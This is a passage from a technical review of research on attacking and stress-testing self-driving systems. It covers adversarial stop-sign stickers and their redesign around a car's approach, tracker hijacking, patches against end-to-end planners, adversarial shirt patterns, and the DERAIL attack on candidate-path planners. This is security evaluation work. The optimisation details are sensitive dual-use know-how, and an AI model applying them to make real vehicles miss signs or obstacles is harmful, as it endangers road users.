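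Such training would not help a car that stops needlessly between two boxes, because a better detector would find the boxes more reliably and make the stop more certain. Fixing the problem means changing the planner's rule, which is hard to do safely. Wan and colleagues consider only one of the nine flaws a likely programming mistake. The other eight come from margins and assumptions chosen for safety, and loosening them could cause the collisions they were meant to prevent.

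The researchers suggest making the margin depend on speed, though they did not build or test such a rule. In the 2.7-metre lane, reducing the margin from 0.4 to 0.25 metres at walking pace would leave 2.2 metres, enough for the car to creep through. The right margin also depends on the size of the vehicle, the state of the road and what else is moving nearby. If there is a cone on the bonnet, the operator needs a quick way to send help, because a better detector or a smaller margin would not solve the problem.

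The two kinds of fault also need different tests. A developer who counts only collisions would detect the failure in which Apollo drove into a cone 100 times out of 100, but would miss the one in which the car waited half an hour in front of an empty lane.

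## Whether a perception error becomes a driving error, from 2021

Most studies of attacks on self-driving systems have counted the frames in which a detector made a mistake, not the collisions or needless stops that might follow. In a 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4 per cent of the works they assessed included any test of the whole driving system. For camera object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4 per cent. Whole-system tests were far more common in two related fields, appearing in all attack studies on drones and 94 per cent of those on speech and speaker recognition.

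The difference exists partly because a research vehicle cost about $250,000 and a simulator took a lot of work to adapt. But a study that tests only the detector can badly overestimate or underestimate an attack's effect on driving.

### From missed frames to a missed obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 kilometres an hour towards an obstacle. Its camera detector would normally find the obstacle from 25 metres away, and the car needs about 10 metres to stop. To cause a collision, an attack has to hide the obstacle while the car covers the 15 metres in between, which takes about 1.35 seconds, or 40 frames at 30 frames a second.

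Suppose also that the attack makes the detector miss the obstacle in 80 per cent of frames, and that each frame is independent of the others. The probability that the detector never finds the obstacle is

0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 0.00013, or about 0.01 per cent

On that basis the attack looks hopeless, since the detector finds the obstacle in 8 of the 40 frames on average. But a tracker ignores isolated detections. If it needs three in a row to start a track, what matters is a(n), the probability that n frames contain no run of three detections:

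a(n) = a(n − 1) − 0.8 × 0.2³ × a(n − 4)

The subtracted term is the probability that the first such run ends at frame n, which requires a miss followed by three detections. Starting from a(0) = a(1) = a(2) = 1 and a(3) = 0.992, the formula gives a(40) ≈ 0.78. The car therefore has a 78 per cent chance of never reacting to an obstacle that its detector found eight times. If the car requires six detections in a row, the stricter setting that Jia and colleagues cite, the chance is 99.8 per cent.

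An attack is less likely to succeed if the tracker is already following the obstacle. If the tracker drops an object only after 60 misses in a row, even an attack that works in 98 per cent of frames has only a 30 per cent chance of lasting that long. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the attack takes effect before the tracker has picked the object up.

Real errors are also correlated from frame to frame. In an extreme case, a detector might miss the obstacle in every frame of 80 per cent of approaches and find it in every frame of the rest. The miss rate per frame is still 80 per cent, but the car now fails to react in 80 per cent of approaches, with or without a tracker. If a car responds to a single detection, an attack with this per-frame miss rate could therefore succeed almost never or most of the time, depending on how correlated the errors are.

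### Moving a track instead of erasing it

Jia and colleagues exploited the tracker itself in an attack they called tracker hijacking. For a few frames, the pattern suppresses an object's real box and creates a similar box slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The Kalman filter treats the shift as motion and predicts that the object will continue in that direction. When the detector finds the real box again, that box may no longer overlap the prediction. The false track can then outlast the attack, while the real object goes untracked until the tracker starts a new track for it. As a result, a parked car can seem to pull out or the car ahead can seem to leave the lane.

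On 20 clips from a public collection of driving videos, attacking three consecutive frames hijacked the track nearly every time. Attacks that only erased the object's bounding box succeeded in at most 25 per cent of cases. These tests used altered recordings and went no further than the tracker, so they don't show how a car would have responded.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, used a simulator to study how perception errors affect driving. They inserted errors into the detector's output and fed it to two simple controllers, an emergency brake that engages when a collision is less than 1.2 seconds away and a cruise control that keeps a gap of 1.8 seconds. Of the highway runs in which the car ahead vanished from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent ended in a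 collision. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres.

Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs but caused no collisions. The phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds in nearly three-quarters of those cases. An error's duration mattered more than its distance from the correct position.

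Tracker hijacking can create a false track that seems to cut in for 2 seconds, much longer than most of the phantoms that triggered the emergency brake. When the attack makes a real car seem to move away, the gap lasts about 0.2 seconds, which is shorter than the gaps that led to collisions. The attack is therefore more likely to cause needless braking than a collision, although a commercial emergency brake may well require more evidence than the one Ganiuly and colleagues simulated.

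### Why the altered stop signs failed

In 2023, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested three stop-sign attacks on a full driving system: RP2, SIB and FTE, which later failed against most of the commercial cars in the rooftop car park. The researchers printed full-size signs, filmed them from a driver's position at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch of road. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The car made ten approaches each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

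Five combinations of attack and detector had component-level success rates between 5.2 and 71.2 per cent, but none made the vehicle run the sign, so all five had a system-level success rate of zero.

The highest figure, an average for RP2 against the detector YOLOv2 over nine stretches of road, is misleading because in the furthest five the detector missed the unaltered sign too. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The stickers had a clear effect only in the last 10 metres, after the tracker had already picked up the sign. SIB had a similar problem against YOLOv3. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLOv3 still found the altered sign in 90.4 per cent of frames.

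The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. A sign of width L at distance D appears with a width in pixels of

s = f · L / D

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, D shrinks evenly, so the sign stays small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. The number of frames in which it has size s is proportional to 1/s², which means that a width of about 40 pixels is four times as common as one of about 80. Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight, and so spent much of their effort on close views that the camera records only briefly. The first change was to weight the sizes by how often they occur. The second was to optimise only for distances between the point where the detector first finds an ordinary sign and the point where the car can no longer stop.

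| Attack | Detector | Speed | Sign run, original design | Sign run, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 72 per cent. The weighting alone gave 20 per cent, and the restricted range alone gave 28. The component-level figures changed much less. For FTE against YOLOv5, the miss rate over the whole approach rose from 41.0 to 62.3 per cent, which was enough to make an attack that had never worked at 35 miles an hour work every time. Faster cars were easier to fool because they have to start braking further away, where the sign is small and the patterns hide it best.

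The original result of zero does not hold for all tracker and braking settings. With gentle braking and the tracker settings of Apollo and Autoware, which drop a track after 6 and 5 missed frames respectively, the original FTE attack made the car run the sign in 20 and 50 per cent of approaches at 35 miles an hour. With hard braking, the rate returned to zero. As in the worked example, the simulation also decided independently for each frame whether the car detected the sign, so it probably understates how often a real pattern would hide a sign throughout an approach.

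The type of object mattered too. An earlier adversarial T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer from a detector, caused the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs in its original form and 82 per cent after a redesign. The researchers added this pattern digitally to videos of real people. A high miss rate on a critical stretch of road can therefore cause a crash even when the pattern was designed only to fool the detector.

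Shen and colleagues had tried stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light, and they too found that the component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

### Patches against complete driving programs

Wong and colleagues designed patches against end-to-end driving models, rather than the detectors that stop-sign attacks target. They tested the models in NEAT, TCP and Rails, three programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a competition that scores driving programs on how much of a route they complete and which traffic rules they break. They ran each program as submitted, including its controller and any GPS rules. NEAT and TCP plan waypoints, which their GPS rules can override, while Rails outputs commands directly and uses no GPS targets.

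| Program | Patch designed to stop the car | Patch designed to steer it | Same steering patch, GPS rules switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stopped | Car stayed in its lane | Car left its lane |
| NEAT | Car stopped | Car followed its normal turn | Car still followed its normal turn |
| Rails | Car stopped | – | – |

The same method produced a working stopping attack on all three programs, but each program needed its own patch. In the TCP tests, the car drove past both random noise and a patch designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting. The patch that allowed for the lighting stopped the car in each of three trials.

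The steering patches did mislead the networks. On a straight road, they made TCP's waypoints point left as intended, but the steering command did not follow the waypoints. To test how much the rules contributed, Wong and colleagues replaced the planned direction with a constant left turn, which is more control than any patch could give. The car still stayed in its lane. They calculated that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

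NEAT probably also resisted the attack because the patch's effect was too weak or too brief. The patch weakened the planned right turn, but the car made the turn even without the rules. When the researchers imposed a constant wrong angle instead, the car left its lane, so the controller can evidently pass on a wrong direction.

Stopping the car may be easier because the GPS rules correct only its direction. A path can shrink almost to nothing without pointing the wrong way, in which case the rules have nothing to correct. A car stranded in traffic is a problem, but usually a less serious one than a car steered into the opposite lane.

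The study covered only two stretches of road and tested older programs that no commercial car uses. A fixed patch is also a weak steering attack. Sun and colleagues later used a responsive screen to redirect TCP on most of their routes. The two teams may have run TCP with different safeguards, so their results are hard to compare directly, but they suggest that rules that stop a fixed patch may not stop an attacker who can correct mistakes.

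*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts separately how often a car is blocked, leaves the road, strays from its route or hits something, because a single route-completion score would not distinguish a car that stops from one that runs off the road. In early 2026, *AD²* described closed-loop research on attacks against end-to-end driving as very limited.

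*ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a newer vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning as it drives. In closed-loop tests, attacks on the planned trajectory succeeded 72 per cent of the time against the first version and 48 per cent against the second. Attacks that changed the meaning of the written reasoning succeeded 48 to 62 per cent of the time against the first and 40 to 44 per cent against the second. These rates count changes to the model's output, not crashes. But in drives that were already unsafe without an attack, the car entered the wrong lane or left the road sooner when attacked.

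### Two pedestrians and a flower

A patch on a wall soon leaves the camera's view as the car drives past. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) instead put an adversarial pattern on the T-shirts of simulated people, who could walk along with the car. The pattern was a red camellia, altered so that a detector would mistake it for a stop sign. They had no access to the target's parameters and optimised the pattern against YOLOv5. YOLOv5 reported a stop sign in 32.6 per cent of test images with the altered flower and 0.7 per cent of those with the ordinary one.

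The target was SimLingo, one of the two models that Sun and colleagues hijacked. Of the 27 driving programs available, it was the only one that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there were none. The researchers removed the stop sign from a junction in CARLA and put pedestrians on the pavement there. A shirt is much smaller than a road sign, so in some tests two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern, with the halves lined up from the camera's viewpoint. A run counted as a success only if the car stopped completely while the model was reporting a stop sign.

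| Shirts | One pedestrian, still or walking | Two standing still | Two walking with the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Altered flower | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A single pedestrian never stopped the car, even though the model reported more stop signs than pedestrians. Two pedestrians stopped it only when they walked. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, this was because the walking pair stayed in view longer, and repeated cues slowed the car before it reached the junction.

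The evidence that movement matters is fairly good. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 5 against 0 only about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence for the adversarial pattern is much weaker, since chance would produce a gap as large as 5 against 3 about 65 per cent of the time. The pattern also didn't increase stop-sign detections (22.3 per run for the walking pair with altered flowers, 23.0 with ordinary ones), so anything red and roughly round may have been enough.

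The junction also contributed to the attack's effect. SimLingo reported a stop sign about six times per run even when there was neither a sign nor a pedestrian, presumably because it had learned to associate junctions with stop signs. The attack made a cautious model slightly more likely to stop where it already tended to, causing a needless halt before the junction.

### Injecting errors without an attacker

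Researchers can also study how perception errors affect driving by inserting the errors directly, without an attack. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a simulated car crossing a junction without traffic lights, where five cars on the other road had right of way. They call any false output of the perception stage a hallucination, whether it adds, removes or misplaces an object. Their program alters the list of vehicles just before it reaches the controller, which looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it.

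Of the 18,356 simulations, 9,661 had injection switched on. The table compares the odds of a collision with injection on to the odds with it off, where odds are collisions divided by runs without one.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| A real car goes missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 |
| Positions are rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| A phantom car appears | 2.23 |
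| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not significant) |

Overall, injecting perception errors raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 3.09, from a baseline of collisions in a little over 1 per cent of runs. Missing a real car was more than twice as dangerous as detecting a phantom one, as expected when the controller is choosing a gap in which to cross.

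Within each type, the effect depended on whether the error affected information the car needed. Adding or removing the first of the crossing cars raised the odds about sixfold, but doing the same with the third car lowered them to a quarter of the normal level. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds by a factor of 7.23, while the same rotation to the left made no significant difference. A delay of 0.29 seconds did no measurable harm, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. A detector's average accuracy would not show these differences, because it weights every object equally.

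Nascimento and colleagues also varied how often the errors occurred. Injection probabilities of 1 and 5 per cent did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while 50 per cent multiplied them by 8.53. In half of the settings, however, the program decided only once, at the start of the run, whether to inject a permanent error. At a probability of 1 per cent, 99 of every 100 such runs therefore contained no error, so the results do not show that rare errors are harmless.

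This also casts doubt on a second result, the car's smallest distance from other traffic. That distance averaged 8.62 metres without injection and 1.73 metres less in the runs with the permanent setting. The five probabilities average about 18 per cent, so fewer than one in five of those runs can have contained an error. Errors could explain the whole drop only if they reduced the distance by about 9.5 metres in each run that had one, which is more than the 8.62-metre average. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures do not show the same problem, since they stay near the normal level when errors are rare.

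The method needs no sensor model or attack, so it is quick and can test any controller. For the same reason, it can't show whether an attacker could produce a given error. The junction and the controller were also very simple.

### Small cars

Simulated cars respond exactly as their programmers specify, and full-size cars are expensive and dangerous to test. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tests attacks on small robot cars that follow a track at walking pace. A network uses the lower half of each camera image to pick a point to steer towards. Most of the attacks assume that someone has already broken into the car's software, but one instead uses a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. In each of ten runs of this attack, the car drove normally for five seconds, and then the false lines appeared for eight.

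With the false lines, the steering value shifted by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the steering command inside the car and less than 0.1 when they only delayed or dropped camera frames. The false lines therefore clearly affected a physical vehicle that was driving itself. But the shift is measured from the car's average steering in normal driving, so a car that correctly follows a bend also scores above zero. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often the car left the track.

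The car had one camera and no tracker, map or GPS rules, so it had no way to correct a perception error. Sun and colleagues' indoor test with model cars had the same limitation. Tests with small cars can confirm that a pattern still works when seen through a real camera and that it changes how a physical car drives, but these cars lack the later stages that stopped most of the stop-sign and steering attacks.

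### Attacks on public roads

None of these experiments involved traffic on a public road. The San Francisco protesters did disable robotaxis in traffic, but with ordinary traffic cones. Experiments can't show whether anyone has used an optimised pattern or object in the same way.

Crash reports are poorly suited to finding real attacks with adversarial objects. Nascimento and colleagues examined the reports on automated vehicles that the US road-safety regulator collected from 2021 to 2025, and found that junctions were among the most common locations. They were looking for a realistic test scenario and did not investigate whether anything had deceived the cars' sensors. To recognise an adversarial object, an investigator would need the object itself or good footage of it, and the detector's output at the time. A sticker that hid a stop sign from the detector might pass for graffiti, and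 if the car ran the sign without hitting anything, there might be no report. An absence of recorded cases would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

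## End-to-end planners tested with inserted pedestrians and obstacles, from 2025

An end-to-end planner can fail to brake for an undisguised pedestrian. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such failures by adding clearly visible people and cars to driving scenes, or removing them, and comparing the planners' paths. They have mainly tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world-action models (WAMs), whose designers hoped they would handle rare hazards better than earlier systems.

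### Why broad training was supposed to help

Recorded driving contains very few emergencies. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 per cent of driving time, or under 11 seconds in ten hours. A planner trained only on such recordings has almost no examples of hard braking to learn from.

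Because a VLA was first trained on images and text, it may recognise a fallen tree or a child chasing a ball even if no driving log contains one. It can output its driving actions as words or special tokens, or pass its internal features to an *action head*, a smaller network that turns them into a path. A WAM learns to turn noise into a path much as its video generator turns noise into footage. The argument for WAMs is that a network that can generate the next few seconds of a scene has already learned how things move.

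Models of both kinds have topped the standard benchmarks. But as Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactBench-AD*, most scenes in those benchmarks are uneventful, so high scores don't show whether the models can handle a sudden hazard.

### One object added to a real scene

If a planner slows down in a scene with a pedestrian, the cause could be the pedestrian, the junction behind them or the car's own earlier braking. A counterfactual pair of scenes, one with the pedestrian and one without, isolates the pedestrian's effect as long as nothing else differs. Some planners generate paths from random noise, so Theodoridis and colleagues used the same random seed for both scenes in each pair.

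They built their pairs from 3,228 scenes in NAVSIM, a public benchmark of recorded driving, and 1,045 scenes in a dataset from Nvidia. The recording car was travelling at 5 to 40 kilometres an hour. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stopped car into each scene, one at a time. They put each object where the recording car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, so a car that drove on as recorded would hit it.

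The inserted figures are ready-made 3D models, whereas earlier researchers had trained GANs to draw pedestrians. The program estimates the road surface from lidar points, places the figure on it and renders it with a shadow where it touches the ground. It hides any part that a nearer object would cover, matches the camera's blur, noise and colour, and repeats the process for earlier frames and other camera views. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow change. An ordinary detector found the inserted object in 99.3 per cent of the front-camera images.

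A plan counts as safe if it causes no collision in its first four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays on the drivable area. The main score is

ΔP = P(y_E; S_E) − P(y_O; S_E)

Here y_E is the plan for the edited scene, y_O is the plan for the original, and P is the share of plans that are safe. Both plans are scored in the edited scene S_E, so the second term is how often the planner would have been safe if it had ignored the object.

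The warning times matter because some of these collisions are unavoidable. A car travelling at speed v that has to stop within a distance s must brake at

a = v² / (2s)

A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour (11.1 metres per second) with two seconds' warning is 22.2 metres from the obstacle. To stop 1 metre short of it, the car needs to brake at about 2.9 metres per second squared, well below 8, a common estimate of the most a passenger car can manage on a dry road. With half a second's warning, it would need to brake at more than 13. Collisions that even the hardest braking could not prevent occurred only at this shortest warning time, and leaving them out changed ΔP by at most 0.2 percentage points.

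### How six planners responded

The table shows the share of plans that were safe with two seconds' warning. The Alpamayo figures come from the Nvidia scenes, which resemble those models' training data, and the other figures come from NAVSIM.

| Planner | Type | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | 37.8% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| Alpamayo 2 | VLA | 36.2% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
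| AutoVLA | VLA | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| ReCogDrive | VLA | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| DriveWAM | WAM | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| SimWAM | WAM | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a standing pedestrian, but 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe. Only 2.3 per cent would have been safe if it had ignored the pedestrian, so the model did react. When it would have collided with or without reacting, its average speed at contact fell from 21.3 to 12.5 kilometres an hour. The other four planners barely responded. In 35 per cent of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's path moved by less than 5 centimetres on average.

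On the NAVSIM scenes, with fewer cameras than it was designed for, Alpamayo 1.5 produced safe plans 22.7 per cent of the time with a standing pedestrian in the scene. The difference in scenes therefore doesn't explain the gap between the Alpamayo models and the rest.

A planner might also ignore a rendered pedestrian because the image looks wrong. To check this, Theodoridis and colleagues took 308 recorded scenes with a real, nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed data the planner received, so that its own car seemed to be approaching too fast. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced no safe plans with a second's warning or less, and 23 to 29 per cent of their plans were safe with two seconds' warning. Poor rendering is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures with rendered pedestrians, although this test used only vehicles.

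### Reasoning that calls for a stop

The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan, which can show whether they detected the hazard. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the text usually changed to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing down or stopping, but the planned path mostly didn't include enough braking. The two versions described the standing pedestrian as standing in the lane about equally often, in 60 and 56 per cent of cases. But by the end of the four seconds, Alpamayo 1.5 had cut its planned speed by 13.0 kilometres an hour and Alpamayo 2 by only 7.7, consistent with their very different shares of safe plans.

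Part of the problem with stopped cars was recognising that they were stationary. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 24 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5 more often planned to keep its distance, as if the car ahead were moving.

Theodoridis and colleagues measured how much the written reasoning affects the path by swapping the reasoning between the two versions of a scene. A planner might receive images containing a pedestrian with reasoning written for an empty road, or the reverse. Showing the object in the images improved safety more than adding reasoning about it. When the object was visible, the matching reasoning helped somewhat. They also replaced the reasoning with an order to come to a full stop immediately. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, but the planner still collided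 in more than half of the scenes. No fixed text changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 points.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated what determines Alpamayo 1.5's speed. They trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal image features, using pairs of CARLA scenes with and without an obstacle. The classifier detected the obstacle almost perfectly, yet the model's planned path hit the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away. Most of the plans at 8 metres braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

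The planned distance depended mainly on the car's recent speed. Across 273 recorded scenes, it had a correlation of 0.65 with speed and 0.01 with the distance to the obstacle. Removing the record of past motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This is the shortcut that Guan and colleagues warned about. It works well in ordinary driving, where a car's speed over the last second is a good guide to its speed over the next few. Human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at high speed, so the model gets few training examples that would correct the shortcut.

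In another test, the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres, and in the wrong direction. Turning the car also changed the image, so the test supports the finding but does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

### What happens when the planner can try again

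All the ReactBench results are open-loop, but a real planner produces a new path several times a second, so one that brakes too gently at first might still stop in time. Cercola and colleagues tested this by letting Alpamayo 1.5 drive in a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets, with a stationary vehicle placed 40 metres ahead. Across 24 scenes, adding the vehicle raised the share of drives with a frontal collision from about a quarter to about four-fifths, even though braking during the approach at 1.4 metres per second squared or less would have been enough.

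Collisions also occurred in a quarter of the drives without the obstacle, so that control is rather weak. A second experiment had a cleaner control. It used a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording and either let it continue or stopped it. Alpamayo never hit the vehicle when the vehicle kept moving. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit it in 13, so planning repeatedly did not solve the problem.

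### Removing pedestrians and adding stranger hazards

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made counterfactual pairs the opposite way, by erasing real pedestrians from recorded scenes and filling in the background with an image-repair network. A separate detector found the pedestrian in only 8.5 per cent of the edited images. The six planners tested included AutoVLA, Alpamayo 1.5 and SimLingo.

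The recording car was stationary in most of the 246 main scenes, so the researchers also ran each scene with the planner's input speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without seeing the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's position. Only 15 of the corresponding plans made with the pedestrian visible (1.9 per cent) showed what the researchers call genuine avoidance, meaning that the path moved by at least half a metre on average and the average distance from the pedestrian grew by at least as much. The standard is undemanding, since steady braking at 0.5 metres per second squared would move the path that far over the 2.5 seconds tested.

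For planners that process several frames, a false speed contradicts the images, which show a car standing still. But the rate of genuine avoidance was the same at the recorded speeds, one in 53 cases.

For the six planners, removing the pedestrian changed the plans only 23 to 47 per cent as much as darkening the image to resemble night. Three planners drove faster in the darkened scenes, one by 37 per cent.

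The comparison also shows that a collision rate can make a planner look better than it is. At 8 metres per second, the planner DiffusionDrive hit the pedestrian in 7.6 per cent of cases, compared with 40.5 per cent for SimLingo. DiffusionDrive typically planned to travel half the distance that the human driver covered, and SimLingo more than twice as far as the driver. Making the pedestrian visible changed neither rate by more than four percentage points, so DiffusionDrive's low rate came from its short plans rather than from yielding to the pedestrian.

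*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of hazards. An AI image editor added them to nuScenes scenes, following written instructions for 21 tasks, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. The human driver's recorded path is no longer correct once a hazard blocks the road, so each task defines a region that the car must not enter. Seven planners produced paths that entered this region in 78 to 92 per cent of 3,181 edited scenes. The added hazards changed the planners' paths by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average, but this was rarely enough to avoid the region.

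These pairs are less exact than those of Theodoridis and colleagues because the image editor can alter the surroundings slightly, and each hazard's position is estimated by a detection network rather than set in advance. The unsafe rate is also calculated without subtracting the result for a planner that ignores the hazard. AutoVLA responded poorly in all three studies, which provides some reassurance, although the studies used different scenes, edits and measures.

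These studies all tested research models, not deployed robotaxis. A commercial car may combine such a model with lidar, an independent emergency brake or rules like those that kept TCP in its lane. The results show that high benchmark scores and correct written reasoning are poor evidence that a planner will brake, but they don't measure how often a commercial car would fail.

### Teaching a planner to brake

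If a planner already recognises a hazard, changing only its response might be enough. Theodoridis and colleagues tried this with ReCogDrive. Reinforcement learning, the obvious approach, favours the best-scoring of several paths the planner proposes, so it works only if some of those paths are good. Even with 32 proposals per scene, only 1.3 per cent of the scenes contained a safe path that training would have favoured.

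They therefore constructed the right answers themselves. Each follows the recorded route but brakes at a constant rate a to stop 1 metre before the object, or brakes at 8 metres per second squared if that is not enough. The distance covered after t seconds is

s(t) = v·t − ½·a·t²

until the car stops. At 10 metres per second with an object 21 metres ahead, a is 2.5, and the car covers 8.75 metres in the first second, 15 by the end of the second and 20 by the end of the fourth.

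A planner trained only on these examples could learn to brake for any pasted object. The researchers therefore added an equal number of scenes with the same objects safely beside the route, along with unedited scenes, and used the recorded path as the training target for both. They trained only the action head, for 276 steps.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans from seeing the inserted object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
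| The same, with animals absent from the training | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans in real scenes with a stopped vehicle | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Score on ordinary driving, out of 100 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The third row is the strongest evidence that the planner didn't just learn to recognise pasted objects, because its images contain none. They are the scenes described earlier, with real vehicles and altered speed data, so they don't test how the planner responds to real pedestrians. The 54.2 per cent is also better than it looks, because braking alone could have made at most about 75 per cent of the plans safe. A quarter of these tests gave half a second's warning, and stopping in time would have required a deceleration of at least 10 metres per second squared.

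Ordinary training seems to weaken a planner's ability to respond to obstacles it sees. ReCogDrive has published versions from three successive training stages. Across these stages, its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at low speeds the gain in safe plans from seeing a stopped car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. The action head also changed between the first two stages, which may explain part of the decline.

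Cercola and colleagues made Alpamayo 1.5 brake without any retraining. The model starts with a random path and refines it in small steps, each in a direction v that the network computes. The researchers added a second push at every step:

new path = old path + Δt·v − η·∇E

The penalty E grows roughly with the square of how far the path overshoots a safe stopping point, and η sets the strength of the push. If the safe point is 18 metres ahead, a path ending at 25 metres has a penalty of about 49, while one ending at 15 metres has almost none.

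When the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of CARLA plans that ran into it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. In closed-loop driving, collisions fell from 13 in 24 scenes to none. The network could therefore already generate a braking path. But the push was always on in the closed-loop test, and the car typically stopped about 18 metres short of the vehicle, so a practical version has to decide when to intervene. Estimating the obstacle's position from the model's own features worked nearly as well in new CARLA scenes, but the method did not work in the other simulator. Even when retrained there, it could not reliably tell a stopped vehicle from one driving ahead.

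### Switching the choice between candidate paths

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack on planners that use camera images to score a fixed set of candidate paths and then follow the one with the highest score. DERAIL changes the images so that an unsafe path gets the highest score.

Like Apollo's point counts, the final choice gives no useful gradient, so the search replaces the winner with a weighted average of all the candidates:

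average path = Σ softmax(β · score) · candidate

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β gives more weight to the highest score. Suppose one candidate path stays in the lane with a score of 2.0 and another drifts 3 metres sideways with a score of 1.8. With β = 1, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the average path drifts 1.35 metres. Raising the second score by 0.1 increases that drift to about 1.43 metres, which the search can use as a sign of progress even though the planner would still choose the first path. Once the second score passes 2.0, the planner switches to the path that drifts the full 3 metres.

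DERAIL pushes the average path forward, sideways and towards abrupt changes of speed. Bouzidi and colleagues tested two versions of it on four planners. One changes every pixel of the front-camera image by up to 8 out of 255, with a new pattern for each frame. The other digitally adds a single patch to nearby vehicles in the recorded images. The table shows the share of plans that led to a collision.

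| Planner | No attack | Altered pixels | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The pixel and patch experiments had different collision rates without an attack, so each result is comparable only with its own control. An earlier attack that maximised the planner's training loss, with the same limit on pixel changes, caused collisions in 8 to 31 per cent of plans. Aiming directly at dangerous paths therefore worked better than making the planner less accurate.

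The more effective version requires the attacker to have full knowledge of the planner and alter the camera data inside the car. The patch is closer to something an attacker could print, but it had a large effect on only two of the four planners, and the researchers tested it only in edited images. All the tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether later frames would correct the error. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the planners' lack of a final safety check on the chosen path.

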